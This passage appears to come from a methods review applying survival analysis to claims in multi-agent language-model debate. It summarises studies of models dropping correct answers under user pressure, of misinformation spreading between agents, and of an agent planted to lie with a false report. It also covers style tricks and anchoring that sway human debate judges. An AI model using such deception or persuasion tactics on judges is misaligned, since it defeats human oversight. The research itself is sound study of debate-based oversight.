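In this example, debaters drop true and false claims at the same rate, and the separate models show no difference. The multinomial model gives an odds ratio of 1.14 for drops because it compares dropped claims with surviving ones, and fewer false claims survive the round. Separate models therefore measure each kind of loss more directly. Nearly all of the difference between true and false claims here comes from refutation, which readers couldn't tell from the single odds ratio of 1.71.

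### Agents waiting for a larger reward

Bogdanov and colleagues used the logit model with a separate α for each step. They ran 84,540 episodes in which an agent could take a small reward immediately or wait up to 20 steps for a larger one. The agents ran on eight models under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the persona in the prompt, whether agents saw one another's choices, and whether they had to question themselves before deciding.

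In 14,025 episodes, or 16.6%, the agent took the small reward. (The paper reports 17.6%, probably an average over conditions.) The risk was highest at the start, with 6.2% of agents giving in at the first opportunity. The odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult persona, and 5.60 times as high for a senior persona. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.10, while letting them see others' choices made no clear difference.

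These odds ratios multiply the odds, not the hazard itself. If the hazard with an adult persona were 2%, an odds ratio of 8.65 would raise it to 15%, which is 7.5 times as high.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a restricted mean survival time, the average time that agents waited within a fixed horizon, of 16.47 steps. The horizon was probably 19 steps rather than 20, because with 20 steps the 82.45% of agents who held out to the end would alone contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49, more than the reported mean. For claims, the equivalent measure is the average number of rounds survived, which is the sum of the survival function over the rounds. With the hazards from the earlier example, true claims survive an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 of three rounds and false claims 1.53, a difference of 0.42 rounds. This measure does not assume that the difference in hazard is constant, and it is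 still useful when too few claims are lost to calculate a median.

The study's pooled model gives all eight language models the same hazard pattern over time, shifted up or down, which is a weakness because their actual patterns differed. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had an early peak and a second rise near the end. The researchers also describe no adjustment for clustering, though agents that could see one another's choices may have influenced each other.

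### Time to a first wrong answer

Li and colleagues compared several types of survival model on conversations in which a user tried to talk a language model out of a correct answer. They put 700 questions to nine language models. The user then challenged each correct answer up to eight times, for example by asking whether the model was sure or by claiming expert knowledge. The data covered 36,951 turns.

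The main covariates measured semantic drift, the change in meaning between messages. The Cox models used values that changed from turn to turn, while the accelerated failure time models used summaries of whole conversations. The comparison also included a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Some versions let the effect of drift differ between language models.

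| Survival model | Concordance | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, drift effects differ by language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Weibull, drift effects differ by language model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

Concordance measures how often a model gives the higher risk to the conversation that fails sooner. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of survival and what happened, so lower is better. The integrated Brier score averages this over the rounds.

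All the models ranked conversations well, and their concordance differed little, but their Brier scores differed much more. Always predicting a 50% chance of survival would score 0.25. The Cox models did worse than this from round 3 on, reaching about 0.446 in round 8. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfident predictions of survival and conclude that accelerated failure time models suit the data better.

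The comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. A summary of a whole conversation can include information from turns after the one being predicted, which the Cox models did not have. The log-normal accelerated failure time models also scored 0.000 in round 8, which would mean perfect prediction. That is implausible and may reflect how the score treats conversations that reach the end without an error.

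Li and colleagues also tested whether hazard ratios stayed constant over the conversation. They found evidence that the ratio for drift between consecutive user messages did not (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the other), and stronger evidence against constancy for the terms that let drift effects differ by language model (p = 0.003). They found no clear departure for message length (p = 0.234 and 0.187). A single hazard ratio for abrupt drift, such as the 4.7 estimated for GPT-4o, is therefore an average over turns with different effects. The user's messages came from eight fixed templates, so drift between them may partly reflect the order of the challenge types.

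The researchers used an accelerated failure time model to estimate the probability of failure within the next two turns, 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). On 140 test conversations, it gave a warning before 76% of failures and a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that stayed correct. The corresponding figures for a simple threshold on drift were 62% and 32%. The same formula could estimate how likely a standing claim is to fall in the next two rounds. With a constant hazard of 0.30, the probability is 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

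### From conversations to claims

Li and colleagues followed only answers that were correct at the start, so their data can show how quickly pressure overturns correct answers, but not whether it would have overturned incorrect ones sooner. A study of claims needs to follow both correct and incorrect claims.

Each conversation or episode in these studies also had one starting point and one kind of failure, whereas a debate produces many claims that start in different rounds and can be conceded, refuted or dropped. A reasonable first model would use the logit form with a separate α for each claim age, and include the claim's truth, the debate round, and random effects for the debate and the author. The analyst could then fit it separately to each of the three outcomes, if there are enough cases of each.

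Testing predictions on new data also requires more care with claims. Li and colleagues split their data by conversation, so the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with different language models. If an analyst split claims at random, the test set would contain claims whose premises, rebuttals and neighbours were in the training set, and the model would look better at predicting new debates than it is. All claims from debates on the same question should therefore go into the same set.

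## Whether true claims last longer than false ones

In the hazard model, β compares false claims with true ones, and a positive value means that false claims fall sooner, as advocates of debate predict. But β can also be positive because opponents attack false claims more often, even if those claims are no harder to defend, or because whoever labelled the claims had seen how the debate went.

The evidence comes from experiments that follow whole answers, or a single false report planted in a discussion. The calculations with claims are illustrations.

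### Labelling claims independently of the debate

Using the judge's rulings as labels would make every refuted claim false by definition, so false claims would seem to be refuted sooner even if truth had no effect on survival. The rulings may also be mistaken.

In some debates, researchers can tell which final answer or position is correct. Elasky and colleagues ran each proposed program against test cases and checked answers to visual puzzles against hidden solutions. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of opposing statements, one true and one false, on subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. These methods label the answers or positions that debaters defend, but not the supporting claims. A debater can defend a correct answer with false claims, so supporting claims need to be labeled separately, using calculations, reference works or annotators who don't know which claims survived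 the debate.

Debates can also lead researchers to change the answer key. Debate transcripts led Elasky and colleagues to mismatches between the instructions and the tests in a coding benchmark. If researchers correct labels only where a debate exposed a mistake, any wrong labels on unchallenged claims will remain. A fair correction would also recheck a random sample of unchallenged claims.

Random labelling errors make the difference in hazard between true and false claims look smaller than it is. Suppose half of all claims are false, the hazards are 0.20 for true claims and 0.30 for false ones, and the labeller gets 10% of each kind wrong. In the first round, the group labelled false has a hazard of 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.29, and the group labelled true has a hazard of 0.21. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. If only a fifth of the claims are false, about 31% of those labelled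 false are true, and the difference shrinks to 0.067.

Labelling errors that depend on whether a claim survived can make true and false claims appear to differ in hazard when they don't. Suppose 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims all face a hazard of 0.25 in the first round, so 250 of each kind fall. A labeller who has read the debate wrongly marks 10% of the fallen true claims as false and 10% of the surviving false claims as true. The apparent hazards are then 225/1,050 = 0.21 for true claims and 275/950 = 0.29 for false ones.

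Language models often do the labelling, and they can share the debaters' weaknesses. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) used two models to check whether passages written to mislead contradicted the known answer and supported a wrong one. Only 26.9% of the passages for factual questions and 37.3% of those for moral questions passed both checks with both models. Agreement between the models ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both models also took part in the debates, so passages that convinced them as labellers may have been unusually likely to convince them as debaters.

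Keeping only clearly labelled items also changes the sample. On questions with two possible answers, the passages that passed the checks lowered a single model's accuracy three to seven times as much as the others. A study limited to false claims with undisputed labels might likewise select unusually persuasive or unusually obvious ones.

### Attacks and resistance

Even with perfect labels, β combines how often opponents attack a claim with how well the claim resists. Let a be the probability that an opponent attacks a claim in a given round, q the probability of loss if the opponent attacks, and r the probability of loss otherwise. Then

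h = a × q + (1 − a) × r

The table shows three invented cases.

| Case | Claims | Attacked | Lost if attacked | Lost otherwise | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents attack false claims more often | True | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.10 |
| | False | 60% | 30% | 5% | 0.20 |
| False claims resist attacks less well | True | 40% | 17.5% | 5% | 0.10 |
| | False | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| Opponents attack true claims more often | True | 60% | 20% | 5% | 0.14 |
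| | False | 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.14 |

Suppose a claim has a 0.30 chance of falling in a round when attacked and a 0.05 chance when not. If opponents attack 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the hazard is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 for true claims and 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20 for false ones. False claims fall at twice the rate, although attacks succeed equally often against both kinds. When opponents attack both kinds equally but false claims resist less well, the two hazards are the same as in the first case, so survival curves alone can't distinguish the cases. When opponents concentrate on true claims, true and false claims have equal hazards even though an attack on a false claim succeeds two and a half times as often.

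Irving and colleagues assume that lies are harder to maintain than to refute, which is an assumption about how well claims withstand attack. A debate in which opponents only notice more false claims may still help a judge, but it doesn't support that assumption. Better critics might help if opponents overlook false claims, but if false claims withstand the attacks, the judge may need better ways to check them.

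An analyst can fit one model to whether an opponent attacks a claim and another to whether the claim then falls. Fitting only a model of loss that includes both truth and attacks as predictors would be misleading, because its odds ratio for false claims reflects only how well they survive attack. When true and false claims differ only in how often they are attacked, that ratio is exactly 1. Without the attack variable it is 2.25, which reflects the whole difference in survival.

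Opponents don't choose their targets at random, which makes it hard to measure how well claims resist attack. If they attack a true claim only when its author has supported it badly, true claims will seem less resistant than they are. Researchers could avoid this by telling the opponent to attack randomly chosen claims.

### The MINT experiments

Becker and colleagues similarly separated how often a false answer meets disagreement from how often a debater then adopts it. Their dataset, MINT, contains 10,278 passages for 1,142 questions on commonsense, factual knowledge and moral judgment. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a false fact that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour and propaganda. The style had little effect on how often models answered wrongly, so the debates used the plain version.

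A single model's accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points when it read a relevant false passage. With one exception, it fell by at most 6 points when the passage was of the same kind but irrelevant or empty.

Becker and colleagues ran each debate with three copies of the same model (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B). Zero to three of the copies received the false passage as extra information, and they weren't told that it might be wrong or instructed to deceive. The copies spoke in a fixed order for up to five rounds. In one version they then voted, and in another the last speaker's final answer counted as the consensus.

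A group with one misinformed copy might answer correctly just because the other two outvote it, so Becker and colleagues built a matched baseline without discussion. They gave the false passage to the same number of copies, collected three independent answers from the same model, and chose the majority answer. Any gap between debate and this baseline shows the effect of interaction.

With one misinformed copy, debate was never significantly better than the baseline, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting. With two or three misinformed copies, debate was better by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus, although Llama 3.3 improved on fewer tasks than the other models. So discussion spread a false answer when a minority held it, but partly corrected it when a majority did. Groups in which every copy was misinformed still scored 16 to 45 points below a single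 copy that was not given the passage.

Becker and colleagues then measured how often a copy without the passage adopted an answer it had just disagreed with. A misinformed copy disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed copy. But between the first and second rounds, peers were less likely to adopt the answer of a misinformed copy they disagreed with than that of an uninformed one, for every model and task. Between the second and third rounds, there was no clear difference. The false answer spread because the misinformed copy disagreed with its peers more often, which gave them more chances to adopt its answer.

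This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truth. Becker and colleagues point out that an uninformed copy that disagrees usually has the right answer. Being in the majority may also matter, since a copy that disagrees with the only misinformed member is probably part of a two-to-one majority.

Peers who disagreed with the misinformed copy adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. This may be because a peer who still disagrees with the first speaker at the end of a round has already read and rejected its argument, while the last speaker's argument is new. A study of claims should therefore randomise speaking order, or false claims could seem durable just because the debaters making them tend to speak last.

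MINT also compares true and false information more directly. On commonsense questions, one copy with a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement that three did. One copy with a false passage did only 25% to 28% of the damage that three did. The gap was smaller on factual questions, where GLM-4.7 showed none. True passages may spread more easily because they agree with information the other copies already have.

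False answers were nevertheless hard to correct. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed copies that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. The uninformed majority usually won by outvoting them. Becker and colleagues also added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, but this never raised accuracy. By then the copies had already stated their answers, so pointing out a bad claim may help little unless the debaters can still respond.

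### When a majority changes its answer

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted both the right and the wrong answers lost during debate. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question separately and then discussed it. A collapse is a change from a correct majority at the start to a wrong one at the end, and a correction is the reverse.

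In one set of 1,200 four-round debates, 662 began with a correct majority, and 75 of those (11.3%) lost it. Of the other 538, 144 (26.8%) ended with a correct majority. These counts are consistent with the published final accuracy of 60.9%, since 662 − 75 + 144 = 731 of 1,200. The rate at which debates gained a correct majority was 2.4 times the rate at which they lost one.

However, this set probably includes faulty data. Four Qwen models usually reached a length limit before stating a final answer, so the scoring program used clues such as the last option letter in the text. In a closely related set of 1,255 debates, all 129 collapses came from these four models. When the researchers reran these models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, collapses in the set fell to 22 and corrections fell from 97 to 23. Many of the original answer changes were probably scoring errors, although switching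 off the reasoning could also have changed the models' answers.

A larger set of 6,525 three-round debates leaves out those runs. The number of debates without a correct initial majority again comes from subtraction.

| Model | Correct majorities that collapsed | Other debates that ended correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 of 1,016 (8.5%) | 98 of 987 (9.9%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 112 of 1,094 (10.2%) | 174 of 1,067 (16.3%) |
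| Qwen3-4B | 50 of 979 (5.1%) | 461 of 1,182 (39.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 of 56 (5.4%) | 71 of 144 (49.3%) |
| All four | 251 of 3,145 (8.0%) | 804 of 3,380 (23.8%) |

Right answers lasted longer than wrong ones overall, but the pooled figures depend heavily on Qwen3-4B, which accounted for 461 of the 804 corrections. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates for right and wrong answers were almost equal. The table also understates how often majorities abandoned wrong answers, because it doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another as a correction.

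Argument may not cause this difference. If a model usually gets a question right, a wrong majority may be bad luck that a second attempt would fix. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues had each copy revise its answer after seeing only its own previous response. When every tie counted as wrong, these copies were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than copies that read one another's responses. With partial credit for ties, they scored between 1.6 points lower and 0.4 points higher. Reading other copies' arguments may therefore add little to what a model achieves by thinking again.

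Collapses tended to begin early. Of 253 collapses across six models, 149 began in round 1, 47 in round 2 and 57 in round 3. About 3,458 debates with those models started with a correct majority, so the approximate hazards for the three rounds are 4.3%, 1.4% and 1.7%. In the four-round set, 40 of the 75 collapses began in round 1, followed by 10, 11 and 14 in the later rounds. These counts include only collapses that lasted to the end, not majorities that turned wrong and then recovered, so the hazard of a first loss is higher.

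The early peak may be a frailty effect rather than a sign that answers become more stable the longer they survive. Disagreement among the initial answers strongly predicted collapse, so the early losses may come mostly from two-to-one majorities.

In some results, wrong answers lasted better than right ones. On one set of questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 87 of 472 correct majorities (18.4%) and corrected 42 of 344 wrong ones (12.2%). The scoring favored wrong answers, because a tie counted as a collapse if the majority had been correct but didn't count as a correction if it had been wrong. Right answers did better in the other ten tests of reasoning models.

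Carro and colleagues formed panels of AI judges who discussed their verdicts after reading a debate. When the panel members were similar, judges who were alone or outnumbered gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with right answers had been more confident. In diverse panels, such judges gave up wrong answers more often.

Both MINT and the collapse study track answers, not claims, and their participants had no assigned sides to defend. At most, the results suggest that true claims may last longer than false ones, by an amount that varies widely between models and depends on who else holds the claims.

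### A false report that outlasts its source

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, followed individual statements, which is closer to tracking claims. They wrote 120 stories in which someone moves an object several times. Five agents each saw some of the moves and had to work out together where the object ended up. One agent who knew the answer gave a false report and then left. The other four, all running on GPT-5.5, then held three rounds of discussion.

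When the departing agent left no report, the others reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories, so they had enough evidence without it. When it left the false report, they reached a correct majority in only 37. In the last round, 273 statements by honest agents across the 120 stories still referred to the false report, and 197 of them (about 72%) accepted its conclusion, a share that had hardly changed since the first round.

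In a version where the deceiver stayed and two more models took part, honest agents mentioned the false report about as often as an honest witness's true report. But 70.7% of their statements endorsed the false conclusion, and only 25.4% endorsed the true one.

The design gave the false report an advantage. In the most damaging version, the deceiver invented an extra move after the real last one. An honest witness who had seen the real last move could not contradict this, because the invented move supposedly came later and made the true report look out of date. Agents recovered best when the deceiver had only presented an old report as new. As in the DelibTrace test with a malicious agent, the source lied on purpose, so the results may not apply to honest mistakes. But they do show that a false claim can last without anyone repeating it strategically, if no debater has the evidence to refute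 it.

### What survival says about truth

Suppose a claim is still standing after t rounds. Bayes' rule says how much this should change our confidence that it is true. The odds that a claim is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. To update them, we multiply by how much likelier the observation is for a true claim than for a false one. If the hazards are constant, a true claim survives t rounds with probability (1 − h_true)ᵗ and a false one with probability (1 − h_false)ᵗ, so

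posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − h_true) / (1 − h_false))ᵗ

With hazards of 0.20 for true claims and 0.30 for false ones, each round a claim survives multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true is 63% after four rounds and 74% after eight. Reaching 90% would take 17 rounds, and only about 2% of true claims would survive that long. If the hazards change between rounds, the total multiplier after any round is the survival function of true claims divided by that of false ones.

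A claim's initial probability of being true matters more than whether it survives four rounds of debate. Surviving them raises an 80% probability to 87% and a 20% probability to only 30%.

The round in which a claim is refuted or conceded is also evidence of whether it is true. A loss in round 1 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.20/0.30, which lowers an even chance to 40%. If the claim instead survives three rounds and loses in the fourth, it is about as likely to be true as false, because surviving the earlier rounds raised its odds by about as much as the loss lowers them. Marking every refuted or conceded claim as false would therefore mislabel many true ones.

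The formula also assumes that all false claims are equally vulnerable. Suppose half of them have a hazard of 0.40 and the other half have the same hazard as true claims, 0.20. The average hazard of false claims in round 1 is still 0.30. After eight rounds, though, the probability of truth is only 65%, not 74%, and it can never rise above 67%, because further rounds can't separate true claims from false ones with the same hazard.

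Knowing which claims were attacked can reverse the conclusion. Suppose opponents attack 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and 70% of attacked claims survive whether they are true or false. A true claim then has a 14% chance of being attacked and surviving (0.2 × 0.7), and a false claim has a 42% chance. If true and false claims are equally common to begin with, a claim that has survived an attack is only 25% likely to be true, while a claim that was not attacked is 67% likely to be true, because opponents tend to leave true claims alone. Being attacked is therefore evidence against a claim in this example, and surviving does nothing to offset it. If false claims survived attacks less often than true ones, surviving would itself be evidence of truth.

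### Whether survival matters to the judge

Even if a claim's survival carries some information about whether it is true, a judge may not use that information. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same in the three pairings of debaters and judges where debate helped, so which claims survived the rebuttals affected few decisions.

The judges did use the critic's opening, mainly to avoid endorsing wrong solutions. They endorsed these 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the solution's author. The small role of rebuttals may be specific to these debates, which had only two rounds of speeches and concerned code and puzzles that a judge could partly check for itself. Whether a claim survives rebuttal might matter more when a judge has no other way to assess it.

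Judges also differ in how they treat a critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues examined samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking or only summarised the debaters' arguments. Where debate helped, judges checked in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts that involved a critic. In the other two pairings, a critic's presence made checking rarer. The rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B. A judge that only summarises could mistake an unanswered claim for an established one.

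Human judges might make more use of the later rounds, but the evidence so far can't show whether they do. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate, while hearing a single adviser did not (accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after). The judge questioned the adviser, but its claims could last to the end without an opponent attacking them. This result fits the idea that a claim's survival helps people only when someone is trying to defeat the claim, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that people benefit from hearing both sides once.

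Carro and colleagues asked judges for answers only before the debate and after all three rounds had ended, so their results don't show which exchange changed a judge's mind. In a more direct test, judges would estimate after every round how likely each disputed claim is to be true, and a random half of them would not see the reply to an attack. If judges who saw a claim survive the attack trusted it no more than those who saw only the attack, its survival would not have affected their judgment.

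## Whether fluent, confident or repeated claims last longer

A false claim may survive because opponents overlook it or lack the evidence to refute it. Debaters and judges may also be slower to reject a claim that reads smoothly, sounds certain or has been repeated. If false claims benefited from this more than true ones, a claim's survival would be weaker evidence that it is true.

No published study has followed individual claims through a debate to see whether fluent, confident or repeated ones last longer. The evidence comes from experiments that measured judges' verdicts, ratings of statements or arguments, debaters' confidence, and the similarity between arguments. The hazards in this section are invented to illustrate the methods.

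### Measuring fluency

Fluency is how easily a text reads. Human raters can score it directly, but they may give higher marks to claims they agree with, so their instructions should limit the score to ease of reading. The instructions for an AI rater in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) exclude factual accuracy, persuasiveness and formality, and do not treat technical language as a fault. Raters should also see each claim without the rest of the debate, so they can't tell whether it survived.

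A cheaper measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability p based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens.

Predictable text isn't always fluent. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) corrects for repetition by combining perplexity with the variety of word pairs in a text. This would help little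 with single-sentence claims, which rarely repeat words.

A claim's perplexity can also depend on whether it is true and whether it has been repeated. "Paris is the capital of France" will probably have lower perplexity than the same sentence about Lyon, because the true version appears more often in the model's training data. If the model is given the debate transcript first, a restated claim will have low perplexity just because its words are already there. It is safer to score each claim on its own, using a model that took no part in the debate, since models tend to assign lower perplexity to their own text.

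Most of the AI judges in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity. But in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity would account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even among answers with the lowest perplexity, judges still favoured their own, clearly on coding tasks but barely on health questions. These studies measured ratings of whole answers, so they give reason to expect that fluency protects claims, but they don't estimate how much.

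### The confidence of a claim and of its author

Researchers can measure a claim's confidence from its wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely", but excludes any that closely follow a negation, as in "not clearly". Word lists miss other ways of sounding sure. In a sample sentence from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), there is "little chance" that anyone other than a named novelist directed *Mata*. This is a strong claim, but it contains none of the listed words. That study instead uses a language model to rate each statement's assertiveness from 0 to 1.

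*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the words models use to express certainty or doubt are unreliable signs of their confidence. This matters less if the question is whether confident wording helps a claim survive the debate, regardless of how confident the model is.

Researchers can also ask a debater how likely each of its claims is to be true. Models use such scales unevenly. In *CRAwDAD*, where the prompt encouraged confidence, neither model gave a figure below 60%, and both mostly avoided the range from 65% to 80%. The models changed their answers more often when their opponent was more confident, but the study could not separate the effect of better arguments from the effect of the number itself.

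Another option is to read the probability a model gives to each possible answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* did this with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, by asking for a single letter with reasoning switched off. The models gave the answer they already held a probability close to the maximum, and it barely changed even after the other debater objected.

Agreement ratings were more sensitive. The models rated their own earlier position on a seven-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", after reading either an objection or filler text of similar length. With the objection, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's rarely changed. Studies of claims should therefore measure how strongly a model endorses each claim, since a model may lose confidence without changing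 its answer.

Each of these measures mixes the confidence of a claim with the habits of its author. Suppose Alice's claims average 0.8 in confidence and Bob's average 0.6. A claim rated 0.7 is hesitant for Alice but confident for Bob. An analyst can separate the two effects by including both the author's average and the claim's difference from that average in the survival model. If only the author's average predicts survival, confident models may just be better debaters.

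### Counting repetitions

Repetition can be measured by how many times a claim's author has stated it beyond once per round, up to the end of the previous round. Counting over the claim's whole lifetime would be misleading, because only claims that survive can keep being repeated. Counting only the statements beyond one per round is more useful than counting all restatements, because a claim usually has to reappear in each round to count as maintained, so the full count would rise with age for nearly every surviving claim.

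Lai measured repetition by comparing each argument with every earlier argument in the same debate and recording the highest similarity:

r(a) = max cos(a, b), taken over all earlier arguments b

Here cos(a, b) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two arguments. The score tends to rise during a debate because later arguments have more earlier ones to match. In one pair with a similarity of 0.997, GPT-5.5 argued that the quality of art can be "assessed" objectively, and DeepSeek, on the same side, later said it can be "evaluated" objectively. DeepSeek's argument restates GPT-5.5's, but rebuttals can also score highly.

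Lai applied this measure to 426 debates on 71 motions in six languages. Chinese debates scored 0.047 to 0.053 higher than English ones, depending on the embedding model. When Lai translated a subset of the Chinese debates into English, the gap on the main measure shrank from 0.047 to 0.009. Most of the gap therefore came from the language of the text or how the embedding model represented it, so an analyst using the raw score could mistake a difference between languages for a difference in repetition.

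Lai's study measured text similarity and had an AI judge rate whole debates. Telling debaters to add something new lowered the similarity score in every language, and the judge gave lower ratings to more repetitive debates. Because neither measure tracks individual claims, the study can't show whether repeated claims lasted longer.

### Truth and polish in one model

Truth, fluency and confidence need to be in the same model because they may occur together. Suppose fluency has no effect, and every round removes 20% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 80% of fluent claims are true but only 40% of the others are, the hazard is 0.22 for fluent claims and 0.26 for the others. Fluency would appear to protect claims, although the difference comes entirely from truth. Similarly, an editor who makes a sentence smoother may also remove its hedges, so leaving confidence out of the model could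 make its effect look like an effect of fluency.

The logit model can include all of them:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx + γf + δxf + κc + θr

The terms αₜ and βx have the same meaning as before. The variable f is 1 for polished wording and 0 for plain, c is 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged, and r is the number of extra restatements up to the previous round. The product xf is 1 only for polished false claims, so δ is the interaction between truth and fluency. δ measures whether polish changes the odds of loss by a different factor for false claims than for true ones. If δ is negative, polish protects false claims more.

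Suppose the estimates are β = 0.8, γ = −0.2, δ = −0.5, κ = −0.3 and θ = −0.1, and plain true claims have a hazard of 0.20 in every round. The table gives the results for hedged claims with no extra restatements.

| Claim | Hazard in each round | Survival after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 0.20 | 51% |
| True, polished | 0.17 | 57% |
| False, plain | 0.36 | 27% |
| False, polished | 0.22 | 48% |

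Polish multiplies the odds of loss by e^−0.2 = 0.82 for true claims and by e^(−0.2 − 0.5) = 0.50 for false ones. It raises three-round survival by 6 percentage points for true claims and by about 22 points for false ones. Confident wording multiplies the odds of loss by 0.74, and each extra restatement by 0.90. Adding the products xc and xr to the model would show whether confidence and repetition also protect false claims more than true ones.

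In this example, polish makes survival much less informative about whether a claim is true. If true and false claims are equally common at the start, a polished claim that lasts three rounds has a 54% chance of being true, which is little better than guessing, compared with 66% for a plain claim.

Even with δ = 0, polish would lower the hazard by 4 percentage points for false claims and 3 for true ones, only because false claims start from a higher hazard. A larger fall for false claims therefore does not prove an interaction, so reports should give the predicted hazards for all four groups as well as δ.

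Polish may also help a claim survive partly by discouraging attacks or encouraging repetition. As with truth, a model that controls for attacks and repetition will leave that part out of its estimate of the effect of polish.

### Rhetorical style and human verdicts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a test of polish in AI debate, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, with three speeches each.

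The researchers then changed one side's arguments and rebuttals to take advantage of a weakness in human judgment. They made the speeches longer, added jargon, introduced logical fallacies, or exploited anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information that comes first. They altered the side accusing the culprit in half of these debates and its opponent in the other half. This produced 64 altered debates in addition to the four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

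The style changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. People who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Such styles may have a smaller effect in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some changes affected content as well as style. Their main statistical model has a single coefficient for style, so it tests whether style helps the side that uses it, not whether it helps the wrong side more.

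The main limitation for a study of survival is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same, so they answered the original wording rather than the altered version. The experiment therefore measured how style affected the judge's verdict. It did not measure whether opponents attack a polished claim less or attack it badly, which might also help the claim last longer.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the same side always spoke first within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the first two may just have been easier.

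Style may matter less to AI models, since it made little difference in the MINT experiments.

### Confidence that rises with every round

Prasad and Nguyen measured debaters' confidence in 60 debates between different models on six policy motions. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% at the end. Since only one side can win, the average should have been 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%.

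In debates between identical models that had been told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

Prasad and Nguyen measured debaters' confidence in winning, which differs from confidence in a claim because a debater may expect to win while doubting one of its own points. Their study has no data on how long claims lasted. The debates also cannot show whether confident debaters did better, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

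The steady rise in confidence can still bias a hazard model. Debaters will usually be more confident in round 3 than in round 1, whether or not the argument is going well. If the hazard also falls from round to round, confidence could seem to protect claims when it has no effect. The analyst can avoid this by comparing claims in the same round.

Average confidence in the opening round also varied by model, from 65.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.1% for a small DeepSeek model. This is another reason to separate the confidence expressed in a claim from the average confidence of the model that made it.

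### Arguing for what a model believes

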